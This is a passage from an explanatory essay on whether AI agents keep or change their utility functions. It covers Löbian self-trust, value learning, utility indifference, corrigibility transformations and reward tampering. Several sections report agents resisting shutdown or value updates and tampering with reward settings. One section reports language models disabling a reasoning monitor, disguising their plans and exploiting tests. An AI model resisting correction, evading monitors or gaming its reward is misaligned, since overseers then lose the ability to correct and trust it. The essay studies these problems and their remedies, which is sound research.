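The argument works for any φ, including false statements. If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it already proves that statement.

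### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". A design "tiles" if an agent with that design willingly creates another agent with the same design.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal G. It considers building a successor that uses the same T, the same G and the same rule. The successor will face situations that the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent has to approve it without knowing its moves. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b achieves G". To conclude that b really will achieve G, it needs

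if T proves "b achieves G", then b achieves G.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action achieves G, then it does" only for actions that T already proves achieve G. The first agent would therefore have to check every action its successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. If T proved the statement for all actions, it would also prove that every action achieves G, including, for a chess program, that resigning at once wins the game.

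The agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system if its own system, T, can prove the weaker one reliable. That successor can approve only a still weaker one, so an agent that starts with a hundred levels of trust runs out after a hundred successors. Keeping the same design doesn't avoid the problem, because tomorrow's version of the agent is also a successor that uses T.

G may rank the copy above every alternative, but the agent acts only on proofs and can't find one, so the problem in this argument isn't the agent's goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the missing ability Vingean reflection, which means trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. The paper attributes the opposite failure, putting off a task forever, to trusting a future self for no reason.

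### Proposed remedies

One way round the obstacle is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a successor that may prove theorems but may not act, which could amount to limiting which parts of its own source code an agent may rewrite. The same paper reports two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power, though the agents do not simply share one system that verifies its own soundness.

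Other researchers change the rules of reasoning. Löb's proof requires T to recognise and combine its own proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions and become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences. It offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

An agent could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version.

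An agent that uses updateless decision theory does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. The standard example is a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Under most decision theories, an agent should not pay once the coin has landed heads, so an agent that follows one of them has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent has no such reason because it would pay without being modified.

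In the game with Alice, an updateless agent can keep F0 and still reward her if she can read its decision procedure, because a policy of rewarding her is worth 5 and a policy of cheating her is worth 2. Some strategic changes of function are therefore needed only when an agent's decision theory leaves it unable to keep its promises. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory may matter to their scenarios, but leave it aside. Even an updateless agent would have a reason to give in to the villain with the scanner, because he looks at the function itself. Demski and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an agent's results depend only on its behaviour.

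Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without modification produces the same behaviour. They find this unsatisfying, since an agent that decides everything at the start never has to trust its later choices.

A more realistic agent chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability q that its other choice is red, the expected value of pressing red is $5q and that of pressing green is $10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, although pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent has a reason to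 modify itself into one that plans both choices together.

Demski and colleagues rule out these traps by assumption and prove that the agent then has no strict preference for self-modification. The agent needs to know the rule by which it will choose later, but not what it will choose. The proof also assumes that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent either overestimates the value of its future choice or estimates it as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the results mathematical sketches and think a realistic theorem would need a better account of agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations.

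*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated follow-up, claims to relax the assumption that the agent's estimates are accurate. If the agent misjudges values by at most ε, modification can look at most ε better than staying. As the agent learns, its average error goes to zero, but it may never stop making errors. If it made an error of 1 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its average error after 10,000 rounds would be only 0.01. The proofs need checking by others before anyone relies on them heavily.

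Work from 2026 mostly accepts weaker guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Moser and colleagues argue that better tests alone can't remove the underlying difficulty, because it comes from self-reference rather than a shortage of data. In their framework, the difficulty disappears only if one limits how long programs may run and how many changes the agent may propose. These limits are reasonable for real machines, but they exclude the unlimited future that made it hard to trust successors.

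### The stable preferences nearest to an unstable set

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong asks what an agent's unstable preferences will turn into. He calls it "almost a theorem" that an agent that maximises expected utility is stable under self-modification. His caveats include the cases above, such as trouble with self-trust and other agents that care about its internal structure. He is somewhat more confident in the reverse, that an agent whose preferences don't fit any utility function is under pressure to change them until they do.

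Omohundro's talk has an example of this pressure. Someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she pays $1 for each move to a city she prefers, three moves bring her back to where she started, $3 poorer. She could end the cycle by giving up any one of the three preferences. Each choice gives a consistent ranking that keeps two of her original preferences, so none of the three rankings is closer to them than the others.

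Armstrong suggests an "unlosing" agent, which follows its preferences but remembers its past decisions and departs from its preferences when they would make it lose out. If the traveller starts in Memphis, she moves to Chicago and then to New York, but refuses to return to Memphis. If she starts in Chicago, she ends up in Memphis. She has the same preferences in both cases, but which one she abandons depends on where she starts.

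An agent could also choose by comparing all its possible ways of behaving at once, but Armstrong doubts that an agent with limited memory and computing power could do this. How such an agent becomes stable would then depend on those limits, on how many related decisions it faces, and on any preferences it has about its own preferences. He presents this as a research topic with few results so far.

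One of those results concerns satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough. Armstrong found that they could turn into agents that behave vastly differently. Suppose a satisficer accepts any future that F0 scores at 5 or more, and staying as it is would score 8. It may adopt a new function that leads to a future F0 scores at 6. The endorsement claim is false of this agent, because F0 ranks the change below staying. Armstrong also found that an agent that roughly maximises u might settle into maximising something else.

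Stability therefore explains where change stops, but not how the agent came to have its first reward function. For a realistic agent that nobody else can inspect, "make paperclips" and "make staples" are both stable, and an agent with either goal would choose to keep it over switching to the other. Which one it has depends on what its designer typed in, and we may not be able to infer that from the final function. For example, a traveller who has settled in New York, and now ranks it above Chicago and Chicago above Memphis, may have begun in Memphis with circular preferences or may have had this ranking from the start.

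## Agents built to learn or accept a new utility function

If a designer gives a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will keep it and stop any learning that might change it. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that start out unsure which function is right, or that let people replace the function later. Either kind of agent may end up pursuing something its designer never specified, so it is less obvious that an earlier function settled the change.

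### Dewey's pool of candidates

Daniel Dewey proposed the value learner in 2011. As quoted on the LessWrong page *value learning*, he wanted to give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one, given the agent's history so far. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value over the whole pool. If U1, U2 and so on are the candidates and h is a history, the agent maximises the expected value of

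U\*(h) = P(U1 given h) × U1(h) + P(U2 given h) × U2(h) + …

Suppose the chess program's designer wants either wins or long games, and the program gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can play sharply or patiently. (The scores are invented.)

| How the program plays | Score if wins matter | Score if long games matter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharply | 10 | 4 |
| Patiently | 4 | 8 |

With no further information, sharp play is worth 7 and patient play 6, so the program plays sharply. It then asks the designer, whose answers are right four times in five, and she says she wants long games. Her answer raises the probability of the candidate utility function that favors long games from 0.5 to 0.8. Sharp play is now worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 and patient play 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2, so the program switches to patient play, which looks to a spectator like a change of goal.

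But someone could have written down the program's scores before the designer opened her mouth:

| History | U\* |
|---|---|
| She says "wins", program plays sharply | 8.8 |
| She says "wins", program plays patiently | 4.8 |
| She says "long games", program plays sharply | 5.2 |
| She says "long games", program plays patiently | 7.2 |

This table never changes. A weighted average of utility functions is itself a utility function, as long as the weights depend only on the history. Hibbard builds one in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* by averaging over the environment's possible hidden states. So the value learner has had one constant function, U\*, all along, and only its knowledge changed. Unlike the single function that the representation claim provides, U\* is useful for prediction, because the designer supplies the pool and the probabilities before the agent acts.

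The program also has a reason to ask. Each answer is equally likely, so asking is worth (8.8 + 7.2) / 2 = 8, compared with 7 for playing without an answer.

That calculation scores each future with the probabilities the program will have by then. The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge an action by the utility function it will have after the action. The hedonistic agent also scored the future with whatever function it would have there, which led it to adopt a constant function. But the value learner can't simply write in a new function, because only evidence can change its probabilities. How much protection this gives depends on how easily the agent can produce the evidence it would like.

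### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, tests the idea on an agent that is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. The agent gives each view a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, where a cake is worth 1 under the first view and a death is worth 1 under the second. It can also ask which view is correct, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

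If the agent scores its later actions with its present probabilities, it won't ask. The answer "cake" leads to one cake, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the answer "death" leads to three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If the agent instead scores its later actions with its later probabilities, the two answers are worth 1 and 3, which average 2, so it asks.

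Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to have somebody confirm that cake was right.

The agent can do this because it foresees the answer without already believing it, which can't happen with ordinary facts if the agent updates its probabilities correctly. If it is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each candidate utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now.

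Even this rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent knows it will be able to make three of one product but only one of the other, and will learn which before it chooses. It expects a utility of 1.5, because it will make three of a product that has a 0.5 probability of being the right one. If it then hears that the right product is whichever is harder to make, it expects only 1. It would have preferred not to hear this, although cake and death each still have a probability of 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as that cakes are easy to make. He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

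### Learning that the agent can influence or rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways an agent's actions can affect what it learns to value. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function RB gives 10 and the doctor reward function RD gives 1.

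A process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. With μ for a possible environment, this means

P(R given h) = the sum over all μ of P(R given μ) × P(μ given h).

A process is unriggable if, from any point, the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about its parents.

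| The child's beliefs | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | RB or RD, equally likely | RB or RD, equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either, independently | RB or RD, equally likely | RB or RD, equally likely | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| She will say banker, he will say doctor | RB | RD | Riggable |

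In the middle case, the problem arises in families where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking her would make RB certain, and asking him would make RD certain. No fact about such a family could make both certain, so the child's choice of parent partly creates the answer. But the child can't tell beforehand which parent would say what, so it can't pick a parent to get the easier career.

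Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to push it in a known direction. The converse is false, as the middle case shows, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial version. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour. The replacement may use peculiar functions. In the middle case, it assigns 1.5RB − 0.5RD to families where both parents would say banker, and 0.5RB + 0.5RD to families where they disagree. When the mother says banker, the child doesn't know which kind of family it is in, and the average of the two functions is RB.

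An agent's influence over a learning process can do a lot of damage even when the process is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when white doesn't win. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the swap leaves the average reward function unchanged and the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

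The paper also puts the parents into a small grid world, where a robot can collect money to the north or a stethoscope to the south. The banker function gives 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The father stands next to the robot's starting square, and the mother stands one square further away. Until the robot asks a parent, it assigns each function a probability of one half. The experimenters stipulate that the mother's answer is correct, and compare an ordinary learner with one that pursues whichever function the mother would name if asked.

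| What the robot believes | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Its reward by the correct function | The other learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the robot knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because only her actual answer can make RB certain. In the second row, it avoids learning, because asking either parent would leave it with the doctor function and a reward below 1. It takes the money instead, which is worth 4.9 under its half-and-half function. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and does badly whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

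The learner in the last column uses the paper's remedy, which the paper illustrates with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, or to what they would have written if the agent had never been switched on, what the agent writes makes no difference. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes something similar to the first fix. One system, which can't act, learns a model of people. A second system then scores possible futures by the values those people had when it was created, so it gains nothing by altering what they want.

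These remedies require designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. But designers would want to be able to modify the process if they discovered a mistake.

### By what standard does a rigged learner choose?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the child isn't really learning when it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", because it chooses its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The regress argument then implies that an earlier function determined this choice, and neither RB (banker) nor RD (doctor) can be that function.

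A variation in the paper shows this. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Under RB, asking her is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. Under RD, asking her is worth 0 and asking the father is worth 1. Asking the father therefore scores higher under both functions and under every weighted mixture of them. The child still asks its mother, because it will then have RB, which values that choice at 9. If it asked its father, it would have RD, which values that choice at only 1.

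The sum U\*, which the paper defines for any learning process, does favour the mother. It scores each history with the reward functions that the history makes probable. It plays the same role here as G did for the hedonistic agent, and the endorsement claim is true of it for the same reason.

This standard is odd, though, because a child that can rig the process chooses its career by the size of the numbers somebody attached to each function, which has nothing to do with what either function recommends. Multiplying every score that RD gives by 20 doesn't change how RD ranks futures, so a child with the doctor function would behave exactly as before. But asking the father now leads to a score of 20, so a child that can rig the process chooses medicine.

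Armstrong and colleagues add that the sum alone doesn't show whether the process behind it was riggable. The reduction to one constant function therefore works equally well for a child that discovers its vocation and for one that seeks out the answer it wants. The two cases differ in whether the agent's own actions helped determine which function it ended up with. By that test, the rigged learner does choose its reward function, although it didn't choose the list of options or the rule for selecting among them.

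### Indifference to a switch from u to v

Designers may also want to replace a utility function outright. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes updates that are part of an agent's definition, so they happen whether or not they would increase its utility. Such an agent may calculate that deleting the updates would increase its utility under its current function.

Armstrong deals with this by adjusting the agent's utility to compensate for the change. He first used the idea for off switches. The shutdown signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designer gives every world where the signal gets through the same utility as the matching world where the device blocks it. The agent then behaves as if it believed shutdown was impossible, although all its beliefs are true, and it has no reason to interfere with the switch.

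For a change of values, suppose the agent maximises u and its programmers may send a signal that tells it to maximise v. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility changes from u to

v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if the signal is blocked).

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get from v, and the third adds what it would have expected from u. Suppose the chess program expects 8 points from playing to win (u). If it switched to playing long games (v), it would expect 3 points by the new standard. Its expected total after the switch would be 3 − 3 + 8 = 8. If it would expect 30 points from long games, the total would be 30 − 30 + 8 = 8. The program expects 8 whether or not the signal arrives, so it neither seeks nor resists the switch. After the switch, the second and third terms are constants that can't affect its choices, so it plays long games.

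Armstrong proves that such an agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the switch and of v afterwards. It is also indifferent between becoming a maximiser of v and of a third function w, provided that steering the choice loses it no utility under u. It would still resist kinds of change that its designers hadn't provided for.

The drawback is that the agent does not plan for its own future values. Suppose the chess program can secure 3 wins today or 5 next week, and the switch is due tomorrow. It waits for the 5 because it reasons as if the signal will be blocked, but by next week winning no longer counts toward its utility, and it gets neither. It would also destroy something of great value to v for a tiny gain in u. Because it is indifferent to the signal, it may take the receiver apart if it needs the components. Armstrong also mentions, from a paper he wrote with Nate Soares and others,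 that the agent might not maintain the machinery for updating its values and might build other agents that lack it.

### A goal that accepts updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson tries to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes to it. A goal here is a reward function together with a discount factor. It is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the agent were guaranteed to keep its goal through every update sent by an approved channel. An agent with a corrigible goal therefore gains nothing by blocking updates.

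The construction begins by giving the agent more power to resist. Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing is free. Nothing is then gained by spending effort on other ways to prevent updates, such as hiding mistakes or disabling the channel. The agent's whole reason to resist is now concentrated in that one choice, where the designer can remove it. The new goal rewards each action with the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it really does refuse, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

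new reward = original value of the action with updates refused + δ if the agent accepts.

The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it is indifferent to which goal it has later. It can still act with foresight because the original value already accounts for later steps.

Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. A detour lowers its score by 1 but takes it past a button that disables such requests. With δ = 0.1 (these numbers are also invented), the options compare as follows.

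| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent's best option is to refuse. If the designer banned refusals, its best option under that goal would be the detour. Under the new goal, its best option is to take the direct route and accept shutdown, which is what the designer wanted.

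Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, and that until someone requests an update, the agent pursues the original goal as well as an agent that still has it. No other corrigible goal does better. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. The proofs assume that the original goal doesn't refer to itself and that the environment responds to what the agent does, not to the goal it has, so they don't cover bargainers like Alice. The agent also has no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so doesn't lower its utility, so the designers must ensure that disrupting the update channel lowers it at least slightly. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates, but it assumes that a list of the actions that would create uncorrectable agents is available.

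The experiments are small. In a grid world with one approved shutdown channel and one unapproved one, agents were meant to disable only the unapproved channel. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually did this, while those trained by the other methods almost never did. In a second grid world, about picking fruit, giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as training it on the transformed goal.

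The August 2026 version adds an experiment on three language models, which had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A second model monitored their reasoning, and the prompt warned them that the monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The models still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, which is consistent with the theory, because the transformation makes a goal correctable without making it better. The models only read about the goal in a prompt, so the result is much stronger evidence that they can follow such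 a description than that training would give them the goal.

### A permission written in advance

In Armstrong's and Hudson's designs, the agent's utility function allows a change, but the programmers choose the new function. Premise 4 of the regress argument, that only the agent's own actions change its function, is therefore false of Armstrong's indifferent agent. Hudson's agent does act when it accepts an update, but it commits to accepting before it knows what the update will contain.

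A defender of the regress argument will object that the earlier function still settled the change, because somebody wrote into it that the agent would accept whatever the programmers sent. The indifferent agent lets the signal through because its utility includes the two compensating terms. Hudson's agent accepts because its new goal scores every action as if the agent had refused updates, and adds δ for accepting. An agent with plain u, or with the goal Hudson started from, would usually resist.

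This is correct for the endorsement claim. The indifferent agent's full utility is the same whether or not it switches, and under Hudson's new goal, accepting scores 10.1 and refusing scores 10. Without δ, both would score 10 under the new goal, which still satisfies the claim, but the agent would need a tie-breaking rule to choose. Accepting scores lower than refusing only under the original goal, where accepting scores 5 and refusing scores 10.

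But an initial function can permit a change without determining what the new function will be. Suppose two indifferent chess programs start with different functions, one playing for wins and the other for draws, and the same programmers send both of them the function for long games. Both end up with that function. If two identical programs instead receive functions from programmers who disagree, they end up with different ones. The final function varies with the programmers and not with F0. The determination claim holds only because it counts the signal among the agent's circumstances, and here those circumstances determine everything about the new function except that the agent adopts it.

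F0 retains control only over whose instructions count, which the agent's original design determines. The indifferent agent accepts only the kind of change its program provides for, and Hudson's agent is designed to accept updates only from approved channels. Even this control may not last, because an approved update can install an ordinary goal that has not been through the transformation, and an agent with that goal has a reason to refuse the next update.

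## Learning systems whose reward is set by an outer process

In Armstrong's and Hudson's designs, people supply the new reward function and the agent allows the change. An agent has even less control over its reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, while somebody else writes the reward rule. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) always treat the computation of reward as part of the environment.

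Sutton and Barto's general rule, which the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduce, is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside the agent. The reward computation counts as external even if it happens on a chip in a robot's body or in an animal's brain, and even if the agent knows exactly how its reward depends on its actions. Sutton and Barto put the computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to alter it at will.

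Under this convention, no agent can freely change its own reward function. But the convention is a rule for setting up problems, and a designer can break it by mistake, as happened when the bug in the chess interface put the scoring function within the program's reach. *REALab* (2020), a platform for experiments on tampering, dropped the assumption that feedback is secure, because a real-world agent may be able to corrupt its human supervisors or the code that computes its reward.

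### Maximising a reward that can change

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the settings of the reward function as something that can change from step to step, partly through the agent's actions. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the settings are the numbers d and r. Let s2, s3 and so on be the states of the world after the agent's first action, and let θ1, θ2 and so on be the settings at each step. On step 1, two kinds of agent would maximise these totals:

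Standard: R(s2; θ2) + R(s3; θ3) + R(s4; θ4) + …

Current-function: R(s2; θ1) + R(s3; θ1) + R(s4; θ1) + …

The standard agent can increase its total reward by moving diamonds or by altering the settings. The current-function agent scores every future state with θ1, which is already in place when it acts, so it can't gain anything by changing the settings to give more reward later. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

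The second formula doesn't specify how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. An agent that foresees that new settings would change its actions is the same as the realistic agent, while one that doesn't foresee this plans like the ignorant agent. The paper works out what the best policy for each kind of agent would do in the grid, where the settings wrongly reward rocks until the agent walks over the user's tile.

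| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and the settings tiles | Rocks |
| Current-function, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor seeks out the settings tiles | Diamonds |
| Learns what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

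The foresighted agent protects a mistake in its reward function, while the agent that ignores changes to the function does what the user wanted. A chess program that ignores such changes could ruin itself through an unlucky tie-break, because it could reset its function without losing any reward. In the grid, the agent earns reward on every step that a rock sits in the goal area, so it would lose reward by making a detour to a settings tile and gain nothing in return.

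Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two current-function designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Some common learning algorithms may already favour one or the other. SARSA learns an action's value from what the agent actually does next, and some versions may naturally take later changes to the function into account. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action next, and may naturally ignore those changes.

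Protecting the reward function still leaves its input open to tampering. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and then stop driving. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. But then changing how the agent records its beliefs can have the same effect as changing its goal. Suppose it records 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). If it later adopts a model that records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will favour the opposite behaviour.

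### The experiment with rocks and diamonds

The results in the table are deductions about ideal agents. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with learning agents on a different grid. It borrows a rule from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can change the rules by pushing the words on the board that state them. At the start, the words gave reward for diamonds, as the user wanted. Because there were more rocks than diamonds, an agent could get the most reward by first pushing the reward word to make rocks count instead.

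The standard agent quickly learned to tamper, while the current-function agent didn't. The standard agent received more reward, but the current-function agent collected many more diamonds.

The experimenters trained two value functions for the current-function agent, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. At each step, the agent followed whichever one the words on the board named. It therefore had to be able to read the words, which a standard agent doesn't need to do. It could also push the reward word by accident and start collecting rocks. The agent's own action would cause this change, but its earlier function wouldn't favour it, so the endorsement claim would be false.

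### Whether a trained policy pursues its reward

The formulas above describe agents that choose actions by comparing total rewards, but a trained network may not compute such totals. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued on these grounds that reward shapes a policy during training but isn't necessarily what the trained policy pursues.

He was mainly discussing policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy after each attempt so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose a policy can push either a rock or the reward word. A single number x determines the probability p that it pushes the rock:

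p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When the agent pushes the rock, a simple training rule adds (step size) × (reward) × (1 − p) to x. When it pushes the word, the rule subtracts (step size) × (reward) × p. If x starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 for pushing the rock then raises x to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. The training program uses the reward to make this adjustment. The policy consists only of x and the formula for p, neither of which refers to reward.

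Even a very large reward has no effect if the policy never takes the action that earns it. Suppose pushing the word would bring a reward of 100, but the policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. In 1,000 attempts, the reward has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever affecting x.

A more capable system might learn goals. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training probably strengthens whatever led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later understands how the button works, it can predict that if it pressed the button, it would be trained to press it more and put away less rubbish. If it has come to care about putting rubbish away, it leaves the button alone. The robot reasons like a realistic agent, except that it judges the change by a goal it has learned rather than by the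 reward function its trainer used.

One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, so it must produce policies that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care only about passing on genes. Training also selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only at the goal, which is the only red object in the maze, training selects as strongly for seeking red objects as for seeking reward.

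If Turner is right, premise 2 of the regress argument fails for many trained systems when "the function in force" means the reward function. A policy may push the reward word because pushing it used to clear a path to the rocks. In that case, nothing used a reward function to compare the futures with and without the push. If the policy has learned a goal, the endorsement claim may be true of that goal, but someone would have to identify the goal without relying on the behaviour it is meant to explain. The determination claim still holds, because the initial weights, the training algorithm and the system's experience, including any random choices, fix what the policy does.

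### Replies to Turner and the later evidence

Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to eventually find the policy with the highest total reward, provided that the agent keeps trying all its options. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and that people can decide never to try a drug they expect to find highly rewarding.

A stronger reply is that some systems do use a reward function to choose their actions. A program that simulates possible futures and picks the one with the most reward is pursuing reward in the ordinary sense, as the current-function agent is. Turner's critics expect the most capable systems to plan this way, at least for important decisions. Turner's argument covers a class of training methods, so it doesn't show that every future system will be indifferent to reward.

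Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had argued that a system couldn't come to seek reward early in its training because it wouldn't yet have the concept. But training text exposes a language model to the concept of reward, and to descriptions of machines that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since withdrawn this argument and now considers systems that seek reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce them spontaneously.

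Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the best-known experiment on the question, trained language models on a series of tasks that invited increasingly blatant cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. It then gave the models the chance to edit their own reward function, which they did in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner takes this rarity as support for his view. The few edits show that training on milder cheating can lead to tampering, but they don't show why the models tampered. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be pursuing reward for its own sake, pursuing it for some further purpose, or repeating how people write about AI.

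Much of what people call reward hacking does not involve changing the reward function. For example, a language model that types in the expected answers to a set of tests, instead of writing a program that works, is exploiting a badly specified task. Turner proposes a stricter test, in which a system that could either get more reward or complete its task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and to have acquired this tendency from standard training.

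The language models in Hudson's August 2026 experiment often disabled their monitor, but by that standard this isn't evidence of reward seeking, because they were following goals described in a prompt.

### Where the reward function comes from

Whatever a trained policy pursues, some earlier process supplied the reward function that shaped it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto describe this process as a search over possible reward functions. Each candidate function goes to a learning agent, which spends a lifetime in some environment and learns from the rewards that function gives it. A separate fitness measure then scores its whole life. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face:

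best R = the R that maximises E[fitness of an agent that learns from R].

The best reward function can differ from the fitness measure. Suppose fitness is the number of games a chess program wins out of its first 100. A program that gets reward only for winning rarely wins at first, so it has little to learn from and wins, say, 30 games. Another also gets reward for capturing pieces, learns faster and wins, say, 55. The search selects the second reward function, although captures don't count towards fitness. The second program may later prefer a long game full of captures to a quick win.

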